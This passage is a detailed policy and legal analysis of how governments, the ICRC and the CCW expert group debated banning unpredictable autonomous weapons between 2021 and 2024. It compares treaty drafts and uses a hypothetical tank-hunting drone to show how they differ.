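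The two bans together leave a gap. The ICRC's ethical concern is most acute for weapons that target people directly, which it contrasts with weapons that attack unmanned objects such as missiles. Warships and tanks fall between the two, because the weapon's target profile describes a vehicle but the strike kills the crew. Boulanin and colleagues noted in 2020 that similar concerns could arise for inhabited military targets, and the ICRC quotes that passage in a footnote. The ICRC nevertheless counted naval vessels among the more suitable targets for autonomous weapons, because their military status is stable. Its recommendations would therefore restrict but not ban a predictable weapon that sinks a crewed warship.

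## How governments responded in 2021 and 2022

The GGE met in Geneva for 20 days between August and December 2021, more than in any earlier year, and the ICRC submitted a working paper. Governments spent much of that time debating whether autonomous weapons needed new law at all. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted at least 20 states, plus the Non-Aligned Movement, that argued for new law in or around the September session. But a government could support a treaty and not the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and governments that took up the proposal usually changed its wording.

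### States that wanted to ban unpredictable weapons

Of the proposals states made in 2021, the Group of 10's was the closest in structure to the ICRC's recommendation. The group consisted of seven Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay), Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. It proposed a CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that target people, and those "lacking sufficient predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability". Guatemala, Kazakhstan and Nigeria had joined the group by the end of the year, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's account of the 2021 talks.

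The word "reliability" could make the Group of 10's ban wider than the ICRC's. If a drone's users know that it mistakes 10% of civilian trucks for tanks, they can predict its effects fairly well, so the ICRC's ban might not cover it. The Group of 10's ban could still cover it for making too many mistakes. The word "oversight" is another change, because the ICRC had included human supervision in its restrictions on lawful weapons, not in its bans.

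Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which generally spoke together, proposed prohibiting weapons too complex for a human to understand or explain, according to a Human Rights Watch summary. Their test applied to the machine itself rather than to its effects, as the ICRC's does. Their proposal would therefore prohibit a weapon that used an opaque image classifier even over an empty firing range, where an error would at most waste a munition.

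A year later, two of these states had moved much closer to the ICRC. Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022) revised a text they had introduced in August 2021. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), written for UNIDIR, compared the revised text with nine other proposals. According to its summary, Chile and Mexico would ban weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The ICRC used the same phrase, but with "and" instead of "or".

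Chile and Mexico seem to have listed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons alongside a ban on weapons whose effects cannot be limited as international humanitarian law requires. The ICRC had derived the first ban from the second. Listing them separately avoided the doubtful claim that every weapon nobody can explain is already indiscriminate by nature. It also suited the two governments' view that existing law was insufficient because those who wrote it had assumed that humans would make the value judgements when force was applied.

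Their rules for weapons that would remain lawful are harder to defend. The operator would have to "be certain of the reliability and predictability" with which the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Nobody can be certain what a weapon triggered by its surroundings will strike, so a weapon could be predictable enough to avoid the ban and still be unusable.

Larger coalitions used looser language. In September 2021 the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2021) warned the GGE of the "danger of unpredictability" in weapons outside human control. The following April Sri Lanka joined a working paper by Argentina and 22 other states (2022), among them Austria, Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland. Anand and Puscas report that these states, like a group of ten that had published a "roadmap" to a new protocol in March, were concerned with weapons "not sufficiently predictable or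 controllable to meet legal requirements". This phrase defines "sufficiently" by legal requirements, which is circular for anyone who wants to know what the law requires. It also leaves out understanding and explanation. Both groups spoke of working together to "prohibit or regulate" such weapons, so a state could sign without agreeing to ban any of them.

By July 2022 the predictability test had almost disappeared from the most complete treaty text of the period, a draft Protocol VI that Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted to the CCW. The draft would have banned weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and weapons with autonomous functions designed for attacks outside "meaningful human control". Anand and Puscas list no separate test of predictability among its prohibitions, although seven of the eight states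 had belonged to the Group of 10 when it proposed one. Nigeria joined the group later.

These governments may have thought that meaningful human control already covered unpredictability. Human Rights Watch treated unpredictability and a lack of such control as the same, describing the weapons the ICRC called unpredictable as those that "lacked meaningful human control". The two overlap, but an operator with a live video feed and an off switch has considerable control even over a weapon whose software nobody understands. Moyes, Article 36's managing director, explained the connection better in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021), arguing that a weapon is predictable enough for legal judgements only if people can understand how it functions, it functions reliably, and they can limit where and for how long it operates. On this account, predictability is part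 of what makes control meaningful. A treaty could then cover predictability through its definition of control, but it would need to include that definition.

### France, Germany and the duty to understand

France and Germany also backed a two-tier approach, but in 2021 they proposed a different boundary, ruling out weapons that operate outside a responsible human chain of command and regulating the rest. The GGE's chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, adopted a similar line in his first draft that August.

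Moyes thought this boundary would exclude almost nothing. Using a weapon at all implies some form of control, and activating one may be enough to bring it within a chain of command. A commander could lawfully deploy a weapon that he did not understand and that was likely to have unpredictable effects, as long as he had a superior and gave the order properly. The boundary would even allow the weapon in the ICRC's example, which strikes civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports, since an officer would have launched it.

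In July 2022 France and Germany submitted a fuller paper with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They kept the narrow prohibition, now for weapons "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command. But their rules for lawful weapons used all three of the ICRC's verbs (understand, predict and explain). Developers, commanders and operators would need "a sufficient understanding" of how a weapon operates, its effects and its likely interaction with its surroundings, which would enable commanders and operators to predict what the weapon will do and explain afterwards what it did.

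The seven states thus followed the ICRC's reasoning quite closely, treating understanding as the basis for the other two abilities. They also specified who must understand the weapon, which the ICRC's English clause leaves open, and let the amount of understanding required depend on each person's role.

Under the July paper, states would commit to develop, acquire or use autonomous weapons only when the weapons met the listed conditions. For a weapon that no one can sufficiently understand, this duty has the same result as a ban, because the weapon could never meet the conditions. The difference between a duty and a ban matters more for borderline weapons, which an army can sometimes make lawful by training its operators better or choosing a simpler battlefield.

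The exceptions are a bigger problem. The seven states called for measures that allow a review of the weapon's conduct after an attack, "unless technically or operationally not feasible". This exception is most likely to apply to opaque weapons, for which such a review matters most. The legal form was also weaker than the ICRC wanted. France and Germany's 2021 outline consisted of measures for each state to carry out domestically, and the 2022 paper asked the GGE to seek consensus on the two-tier approach.

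France belongs to more than one group of states. Bruun also lists it among those that warned against premature regulation, and records its argument that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed the legal basis for the ICRC's other proposals, which were to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and to keep the weapons from targeting people.

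### States that held existing law sufficient

According to Human Rights Watch, India, Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents of a new treaty. Bruun reports that the United States promoted a non-binding code of conduct, while Russia opposed any new norms and would accept at most a manual or compendium of existing ones. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United Kingdom also warned, to varying degrees, against regulating too early.

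In March 2022, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed a set of principles and good practices that addressed predictability. Anand and Puscas note that the six states made predictability a positive obligation for developers, who should build weapons so that their effects in attacks "can be anticipated and controlled" in line with the rules on distinction and proportionality.

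This is very near the centre of the ICRC's legal argument, which is that users must anticipate a weapon's effects in order to limit them. "Anticipated" here means much the same as "predicted". The six states omitted any requirement to understand or explain the weapon. An opaque weapon could therefore satisfy their principle if it performed well enough in realistic trials, but it could not satisfy the stricter reading of the ICRC's sentence. The ICRC had been right that states agreed on the need for predictability, but these governments accepted only the part of its test that they thought was already law.

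The six states also set a much higher threshold for ruling out a weapon altogether. They held that states should not develop an autonomous weapon if it could not be used lawfully "under any circumstances", whereas the rule on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature depends on a weapon's normal or expected use. For example, the six states' wording would not rule out a drone that armies would normally fly over towns, where nobody could foresee what it would hit, if it could be used lawfully in a desert.

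The United Kingdom separately proposed a manual, also non-binding, on how IHL applies. It would have covered which characteristics a weapon needs to comply with the law and which are incompatible with it. If governments had been able to agree on its contents, engineers could have learned more from it about what "sufficiently" means than they can from the ICRC's sentence.

Russia's paper of July 2022 addressed compliance mainly through the people who use the weapons, with legal training for soldiers, legal checks of combat documents and advice to commanders. These measures would help little with software that the lawyers and commanders cannot understand. India's best-documented objection concerned legal reviews, which it regarded as a national matter.

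### China's "unacceptable" weapons

China's position differed from those of all these groups. It had told the GGE for some years that it could support a legally binding instrument, and its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. This structure resembles the ICRC's, but the prohibited category is very different.

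| Point of comparison | ICRC, 2021 | China, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons considered | All weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention | Weapons with a lethal payload |
| Human role | A person activates the weapon but does not choose the specific target | No human intervention or control during the entire task |
| Stopping the weapon | Dealt with in the restrictions on lawful weapons | Nobody can end the operation once it has started |
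| Effects | People cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain them | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets |
| Learning | One example of what can make a weapon unpredictable | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations |
| Combining the conditions | Failing one of the three requirements is probably enough | The weapon must have all five characteristics |

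The last row makes the greatest difference. China described weapons with "all of the five characteristics" as clearly inhumane and suggested that states could ban them as they had banned blinding lasers. A weapon with only four of the five would fall outside that ban. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding more would narrow the ban further, even though China's statement that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons were "not limited to" these five sounds like a way to widen it later.

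China's criterion on learning, which it called "evolution", is the closest to the ICRC's concern, because both were worried about machines acting in ways their users did not foresee. But it covers only weapons that learn by interacting with their environment, so it would not apply to a classifier that stopped learning before launch, however opaque. The criterion also depends on whether the machine has exceeded human expectations, which people may discover only afterwards, whereas the ICRC's test requires them to judge beforehand whether they can foresee the effects. China acknowledged that the criteria for autonomy and evolution needed to be more specific.

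The drone that keeps learning in flight, and so drifts towards attacking trucks, was the clearest candidate for the ICRC's proposed ban. China's proposed ban would not cover it if an operator could recall it by radio. Even without a radio link, the drone is searching for tanks and making mistakes, which is different from killing regardless of target. It is also not obvious that getting worse at recognising tanks counts as expanding its capabilities.

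Some weapons would be neither acceptable nor unacceptable under China's categories. People must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. An anti-ship missile that picks its own target and cannot be recalled does not meet that condition, but it also falls outside the unacceptable category if it discriminates between ships and does not learn.

According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on GGE sessions, Canada questioned the paper's emphasis on lethality when the group discussed it in July 2022, because this emphasis might leave room for non-lethal autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reads the five criteria as cumulative and finds that they leave considerable scope for autonomy.

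In another of the 2022 debates, Austria raised the risk of self-learning weapons that no longer follow their intended programs, and argued that no military wants weapons it cannot control. If so, no army would want the weapons that China's rule prohibits, and governments would give up little by banning them. The more likely danger is that an army adopts an opaque weapon it wrongly believes it can control, which a ban on plainly uncontrollable weapons would not prevent.

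### The chair's draft and the Sixth Review Conference

In 2021, Pecsteen tried to write recommendations that all these governments could accept. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists two versions of his paper from August, a revision dated 20 September with a later addendum on ethics, and four drafts of the final report from November and December.

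In the September revision, the chair linked self-learning to "a risk of unpredictability" and asked for legal reviews based on a full understanding of the weapon. Some delegations had already made this link in the group's 2019 discussions, when they said that self-learning "and associated unpredictability" could pose novel challenges for weapons reviews, according to a summary published by the UN disarmament office, UNODA.

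The chair's wording was narrower than the ICRC's recommendation because it tied unpredictability to learning, so it did not directly address weapons that are opaque but no longer change. It also treated unpredictability as a risk for reviewers to examine, not as a ground for prohibition. But it was stricter in requiring a full understanding rather than a sufficient one. Taken literally, this requirement would have stopped almost any weapon with a neural network in its targeting. Governments probably would not have applied it literally, since each would have decided for itself when its understanding was full.

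Most delegations supported including legal reviews in the recommendations, but they disagreed about how far international standards should govern them. India called the chair's paper overly prescriptive on this point. By December the dispute had widened to nearly everything in the text. In *From “constructive ambiguity” to unambiguous destruction*, Acheson (2021) describes how Russia, Israel, India and the United States repeatedly demanded in the final hours the deletion of the text's most important sections, including the general commitments and the plans for future work. Acheson campaigns for a ban, but Bruun gives a similar account and adds that many delegations considered Russia's opposition a significant obstacle.

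Because the GGE decides by consensus, these objections were enough to keep almost all substance out of the report it adopted. The group attached the rest as a summary on the chair's own authority. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists several points that the chair offered in the summary as a possible basis for agreement. The closest to the ICRC's proposed ban is that it is unlawful to use weapons whose effects cannot be limited in accordance with IHL. This restates part of the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons and does not require anyone to understand a weapon, or be able to predict what it will do, before using it.

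The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021, therefore had no recommendations to adopt. Several governments wanted it to authorise treaty negotiations. The United States had objected even to the word "instrument" in the GGE's next mandate, because it might suggest a binding agreement, and Russia wanted to renew the old mandate unchanged. The conference compromised by telling the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

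Sixteen states responded with a joint statement that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". The frustration extended beyond treaty supporters such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico, since Germany, Finland and the Netherlands also signed.

### Wider support in 2022

The Red Cross was also still far from agreeing on the ICRC's wording. The International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which comprises the ICRC, the national societies and their federation, took up the subject in 2022 under the heading *Towards a Movement position on autonomous weapon systems*. The title suggests that the Movement had decided to work out a common position but had not endorsed the ban on unpredictable weapons.

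In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The states called for internationally agreed rules and limits on autonomous weapons, but they did not insist on a treaty or include the ICRC's test. A more exact text would probably have attracted fewer signatures. The choice of forum may have mattered more than the wording, because the General Assembly can adopt resolutions by vote, so no single state can block them.

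The CCW's parties met again in November 2022, extended the GGE's mandate and told it to "intensify" its consideration of proposals. The group had at least ten proposals by then, and in 2023 governments began to turn them into competing drafts.

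## The rival treaty drafts of 2023

The GGE met from 6 to 10 March and from 15 to 19 May 2023, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico. Governments submitted six working papers, five of which proposed international rules for autonomous weapons.

The two main texts came from opposite sides of the argument over new law. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), and Poland joined them for the next revision. The other text was a draft Protocol VI to the CCW, for which UNODA lists 14 sponsors: Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. Argentina and ten of the other sponsors had submitted an earlier version, *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), in August 2022, and may have changed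 its wording for 2023.

Three governments each submitted a proposal alone: Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) and a longer paper by the State of Palestine (2023). Judging by its title, Russia's paper described how Russia's own armed forces develop and use weapons with artificial intelligence.

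The five proposals use different tests for an unacceptable weapon:

| Proposal | Wording of the test | The ICRC's three verbs | Subject of the test | Machine learning | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft articles | Effects "capable of being anticipated and controlled" | Only an equivalent of "predicted" | Effects | Not in the articles | Restates existing law |
| Draft Protocol VI, August 2022 | Attacks "outside meaningful human control" | None | Human control | Self-learning, in the rules on legal review | New treaty ban, of uncertain width |
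| Pakistan | Effects that "cannot be adequately predicted, understood and explained" | All three | Effects | A source of unpredictability | New treaty ban |
| State of Palestine | "sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable and explainable, and traceable" | All three, as adjectives | The system and how it functions | A cause of opacity | New treaty ban |
| Austria | Effects that "cannot be adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled" | Two, with understanding as a separate condition | Effects | Something to keep under review | New treaty ban |

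### The Draft articles

Under Article 1 of the Draft articles, states may develop autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control the weapons' effects in attacks, as the principles of distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances of use. This looks like a ban on developing unpredictable weapons. It also gives engineers more guidance than the ICRC's word "sufficiently", because the draft ties the threshold to those two legal principles and lists steps for meeting it. Under the draft, developers should rigorously test how the weapon will perform where armed forces expect to use it, have it legally reviewed, and consider limits on its targets, duration, area and scale.

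Article 7 greatly weakens the clause. The sponsors wrote that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation", so the clause places no new legal limit on a government that builds a weapon with unforeseeable effects. They intended this result. The United States later described the draft articles as a response to the need for states to "articulate specifically" how IHL applies to these weapons.

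The sponsors addressed understanding and explanation in Article 6, on accountability, but set a much lower standard than the ICRC did. Under the article, states should train personnel to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of a weapon's autonomous functions, which an operator can learn from test results. States should also investigate incidents that may involve violations, but no article requires developers to build the weapon so that investigators can find out why it struck a particular vehicle.

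The articles do not mention machine learning, though under one clause developers should consider ways to reduce "unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities". An annex reprints the GGE's 2018 conclusion that self-learning needs further study. So a weapon that changes its targeting in flight is subject to the same test as a landmine, which is whether people can anticipate and control its effects.

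The sponsors submitted this text again in 2024 with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Czechia had joined them by the 2025 version (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*).

### Draft Protocol VI

The August 2022 text of Draft Protocol VI has the form of a conventional weapons treaty. It would prohibit developing, producing, possessing, acquiring, deploying, transferring or using the banned weapons, whereas the ICRC's recommendation had listed no forbidden acts. The parties would meet every year and report on their compliance. They could also add a technical annex and update it regularly, and this annex would have been a natural place to work out what counts as predictable enough.

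The text centres on meaningful human control, which the sponsors defined as the human judgement and intervention needed to preserve human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. Operators must also be able to supervise the weapon effectively, interact with it and abort its operation. But the text has no test of predictability, and its definition of control does not require operators to foresee what the weapon will do or understand how it works.

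The ban covers a weapon if its autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" if its use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Like the ICRC's three verbs, the "and" makes the scope uncertain.

If a weapon must meet both conditions, the ban adds fairly little, because using such a weapon would usually be unlawful already. The treaty would mainly extend the prohibition to earlier steps such as development and possession. If either condition is enough, the ban is very wide, because the second condition covers systems "incapable of distinguishing between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants hors de combat" (fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight). That would include a warship's anti-missile gun, which recognises only missiles and which the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted to ban.

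The choice between these readings matters less because each party would also have a separate duty to ensure meaningful human control over "any weapon system incorporating autonomy" throughout its life. A party that fielded an uncontrollable weapon would breach this duty even if the ban did not cover that weapon.

The sponsors mentioned self-learning only in the article on legal reviews. States would have to review a weapon again if a modification changed its effects or use, "including as a result of self-learning process". This requirement addresses weapons whose test results go out of date, but it does not specifically address an opaque classifier that never changes.

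In March 2023 the Philippines, one of the sponsors, tried to bring the two camps closer together. In its *PH Statement 1st CCW GGE on LAWS* (2023), it noted that states disagreed over whether to leave measures for reducing risk to national authorities or put them in a binding protocol. It suggested combining the two, with a treaty making such measures compulsory in principle and each state working out the details. That might have settled who decides on safeguards, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over whether a weapon must be controllable, predictable or both.

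### The three shorter proposals

Of the five texts, Pakistan's has the clause most like the ICRC's. Both clauses use "effects" and the same three verbs joined by "and", but Pakistan's puts the verbs in a different order and has "adequately" instead of "sufficiently". Pakistan did not cite the ICRC, and the resemblance does not establish where the clause came from. These words had been used at the GGE for years by 2023, and Pakistan could have taken them from another government's paper.

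Pakistan's paper left out the phrase "designed or used". Its ban covers a weapon that "has" unpredictable effects, in all circumstances, which fits a weapon that is unpredictable everywhere better than one a commander sends to the wrong place. Other parts of the paper deal with such misuse. Weapons that remain lawful could operate only where there are no civilians, and could not change their targeting parameters without explicit human approval. A drone that learns new targets in flight would break the second rule even if its effects were predictable.

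Pakistan also wanted international verification, arguing that outsiders cannot check national weapons reviews. Verification would be hard to arrange for a rule about predictability. Inspectors can count missiles, but to find out how well an army understands its software, they would need access to the software, the test records and probably the people who ran the tests. Few governments would allow this.

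The State of Palestine defined predictability and the related terms most fully. A weapon is predictable if its users can reasonably anticipate how it will function. It is understandable if they know enough about how it works and what will trigger it to comply with the law. It is explainable if they can later say why it struck a particular person or object, in a way that satisfies legal and other requirements. It must also be reliable, and traceable, meaning that people remain responsible for wrongful outcomes. Palestine argued that states should ban any weapon that lacks one of these qualities, because it cannot be under meaningful human control.

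Palestine's definition resolves several doubts about the 2021 sentence. It names the users as the people who must understand the weapon, and makes a single failure enough for a ban. It also connects predictability with control, which the August 2022 text of Draft Protocol VI had not done. Palestine was also a sponsor of the 2023 protocol draft, and the definition would have filled the gap.

One paragraph of Palestine's paper closely follows the ICRC's 2021 background paper without naming the ICRC. Both papers list artificial intelligence and machine learning as the main causes of opacity, followed by changes in the weapon during use, and both give shifting targeting parameters as an example of such changes.

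Austria put the requirements on the people who authorise an attack. They must have an "adequate functional understanding" of the weapon, including what might trigger it by mistake, and be able to trace the outcome back to a human decision. They must assess the place where they will use it. They must limit its duration, area and number of strikes so that they can judge the likely result, and be able to adjust or stop it. Austria wanted to prohibit systems that cannot meet all these conditions, which it said "would risk" effects that nobody can adequately explain, predict or sufficiently control.

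The word "functional" is a useful qualification in Austria's condition. An officer may learn from good tests that a classifier confuses tanker trucks with tanks in dusty conditions, without being able to read its network's settings. The condition seems to require that kind of knowledge. But the words "would risk" broaden the ban, since almost any weapon carries some risk of effects that nobody predicted. Article 36 summarised the proposal as a prohibition on systems that people cannot sufficiently control, which omits the parts about explaining and predicting.

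### One drone under the two main drafts

Suppose an army wants to use drones to hunt tanks near a town. The drones carry the invented classifier from the earlier example, a frozen image classifier that detects 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for tanks. The area has 10 tanks, and there are 500 civilian trucks on the roads by day but only 10 during the night curfew. One operator watches a dozen video feeds and can call off any drone, but will not catch every mistake.

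The Draft articles apply to weapons that engage targets "with lethal force", which clearly covers a strike on a crewed tank but might not cover one on an empty parked vehicle. Article 36 (2023) made a similar criticism of the word "lethal", pointing out that death is a possible outcome of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. Draft Protocol VI is not limited to lethal force.

Once the drone is within scope, applying the Draft articles is mainly a matter of arithmetic, and nobody has to explain how the classifier works. A commander should consider, among other things, the presence of civilians, the number of military targets in the area and how well the weapon identifies them. These figures can be used to calculate that, before any intervention by the operator, a daytime launch will hit about 9.5 tanks and 10 trucks, while a night launch will hit the same number of tanks and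 0.2 trucks. More than half the daytime strikes would hit civilian vehicles, so it is doubtful that the drone has the "adequate reliability" that Article 3 requires. Launching the same drone at night would probably be acceptable.

This reasoning depends on a contested legal point. Proportionality normally concerns harm incidental to an attack, and the annex to the Draft articles defines it that way. But Article 4 refers to harm incidental to "the use of the weapon system". Under Article 4, a commander could therefore treat mistaken strikes on trucks as side effects of the whole operation, even though the drone aimed at each truck. Wood argued similarly about his drone in the enemy headquarters and admitted that the argument was controversial.

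The Draft articles might even favour using the drone. Under Article 5, commanders may need to consider an autonomous weapon when it would be a feasible precaution. If the alternative at night is an artillery barrage across the road, the drone could well be the more careful choice.

Under the August 2022 text of Draft Protocol VI, the operator matters most. The video feeds and the ability to call off a drone probably put the attack within meaningful human control, although arguably nobody can supervise a dozen drones effectively. If the army removes the radio link to prevent jamming, the operator can no longer intervene. The drone then falls outside the definition of control, and the army breaches the treaty however good the test results are.

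The difference is clearest across four cases, which vary by whether the army measured the error rate under local conditions and whether it kept the radio link. The answers below are for a night launch.

| Drone | Draft articles | Draft Protocol VI, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Known error rate, radio link | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Known error rate, no link | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
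| Unknown error rate, radio link | Probably unlawful | Arguably lawful |
| Unknown error rate, no link | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

The two drafts disagree in the middle rows. The Draft articles treat monitoring as one of several precautions that a commander "may" take, so a well-tested drone can be used without it. Draft Protocol VI calls for a person able to intervene, but its definition of control does not require anyone to have measured what the drone will do if that person looks away. In the third row, the general law on distinction would still apply, and a careful reviewer might conclude that an operator cannot ensure proportionality without an error rate, but the text leaves that judgment to the reviewer.

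Neither main draft matches the ban the ICRC recommended in 2021. That ban would cover the drone with an unknown error rate near the town. It might also cover the other drone if the ban requires that someone be able to explain individual strikes. Neither draft makes this a condition of using a weapon.

### What the GGE's report kept and dropped

Before the May session, Damico proposed a draft of the group's conclusions, dated 6 May, under the title *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023). It combined phrases found in the rival papers, without attribution. Under the draft, states must not deploy or use weapons whose effects in attacks people cannot anticipate and control as IHL requires, which is very close to the wording of the Draft articles. They must also take measures, "where appropriate", to ensure that a system is "sufficiently predictable, reliable,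 understandable and explainable, and traceable". Palestine had used exactly those words in that order.

The combination was awkward because states were to make a system understandable and explainable "by assessing how the weapon system is expected to perform". Like the testing in the Draft articles, this method measures predictability and reliability but does not explain individual strikes. A government that wanted to rely on test results alone could have accepted Damico's sentence without changing its position. Still, the draft would have put all three of the ICRC's concepts in a text adopted by consensus.

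UNODA records that on 17 May Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Switzerland held a side event on unpredictability in autonomous weapons with the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The UN expert group held the last of its negotiations two days later, without observers. Article 36 reports in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) that the meeting excluded them at Russia's insistence and that the talks ended in the early hours of 20 May.

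The adopted text, whose French version is the *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), does not mention predictability, understanding or explanation. The group also dropped the chair's definition of an autonomous weapon, his clause on effects that people cannot anticipate and control, his detailed measures on accountability, and his proposal that the group should next develop "a single set of measures". The parties would decide on further work at their meeting in November.

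The prohibition was reduced to a rule that states must not use these weapons if they are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". In 2019 the same group had agreed on a more specific sentence, which also ruled out weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The group did stress the importance of its previous conclusions in 2023. The 2023 rule does not cover the drone near the town, because an army could use that drone lawfully in an empty desert.

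The CCW Group of Governmental Experts agreed that control over autonomous weapons is necessary for compliance with the law. The agreed sentence omits the words "human" and "meaningful" and does not specify what control involves. The group also agreed that states should, if necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and train its operators. The ICRC had asked for similar limits in its third recommendation in 2021, but the Draft articles also contained them, so their inclusion in the agreed text cannot be credited to the ICRC alone.

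Campaigners thought even this part was weak. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* argued that it could undermine existing law by letting states decide whether any limits on targets were needed. The ICRC was less critical of the limits, calling them important but in need of elaboration. It was much more critical of the prohibition, objecting that the rule applied only to use and so did not stop states developing unlawful weapons. It also said the rule gave no guidance on which weapons were incapable of lawful use, and concluded that it "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". The requirement for systems to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable was dropped because decisions needed consensus, although the ICRC said most delegations had supported it.

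In the same statement, the ICRC went further on machine learning than it had in 2021. It wrote that its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover any that learn new targets after activation, and "perhaps" all autonomous weapons controlled by machine learning. The drone with the frozen classifier belongs to the second group, so two years after the recommendation, the ICRC had still not said definitely whether the ban would cover it.

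## How the ICRC redrafted the rule from 2024 to 2026

In 2021 the ICRC left states to decide exactly what a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would cover, but the GGE's report of May 2023 did not mention predictability. The ICRC then drafted the ban itself, as a treaty article in 2024 and in a legal paper in 2025. It presented both as the recommendation it had made since 2021. The new wording removes some doubts about the original sentence, but parts of it would ban more weapons than the original would.

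### The joint appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023 UNODA announced that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric had jointly called on states to finish negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The ICRC news release *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* calls for a ban on weapons that function "in such a way that their effects cannot be predicted". This wording omits the 2021 recommendation's references to understanding and explanation, and the word "sufficiently". Taken literally, it covers every autonomous weapon, because the ICRC says all of them are unpredictable to some degree.

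Guterres and Spoljaric also criticized machine learning more harshly than the ICRC had in 2021. They called it "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself" and said that letting it control autonomous weapons was unacceptably dangerous. This description, like Maurer's phrase about software that writes its own rules, does not fit a classifier that stopped learning before launch. Only five months earlier, the ICRC had said that its ban would "perhaps" cover all weapons controlled by machine learning.

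The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023. According to the United Nations, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and invite views from others, including campaigners, scientists, industry and the ICRC. The Secretary-General summarised the governments' replies in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024).

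### The ban as a treaty article

The ICRC sent its reply in March 2024 and wrote it as a guide to drafting a treaty. Under its article on unpredictable weapons, states would promise not to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use an autonomous weapon if its design, nature or manner of use does not allow a human user to do both of the following:

- understand, predict and explain how it will function in any normal or expected circumstances of use, particularly what will trigger it to apply force
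- predict and limit its effects in all such circumstances, as international humanitarian law (IHL) requires.

The word "both" makes it fairly clear that one failure is enough for a ban. A weapon must allow its user to do everything on the list, so it fails if the user can predict what it will do but cannot explain how it functions. The draft also specifies who must have these abilities, which the English sentence of 2021 did not. The rule itself now includes the phrase "normal or expected circumstances", which comes from the test for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.

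However, the word "any" creates a new ambiguity. A government could argue that the draft bans only weapons that users can understand under none of the expected circumstances, much as the six states led by the United States had proposed in 2022 to rule out only weapons with no lawful use. But the requirement on effects uses the phrase "in all such circumstances", which suggests the ICRC meant that users must be able to understand the weapon in every circumstance in which the army expects to use it.

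The 2024 draft's list of forbidden acts worsens a problem in the 2021 wording, which seemed to ban a sound weapon because one commander had used it recklessly. Under the draft, that commander's army might also have to give up its stockpile, because the ban on keeping a weapon also applies to one "used" in an unpredictable manner. The ICRC is unlikely to have intended this.

The largest change is that the rule now has separate requirements for a weapon's functioning and its effects. If the rule tested only effects, users of the drone with a frozen image classifier that flies only in closed areas without civilians would have a good case for keeping it. The 2024 draft also requires them to be able to explain how the drone functions and what will trigger it. If they can't, the draft bans the drone, however harmless its mistakes are.

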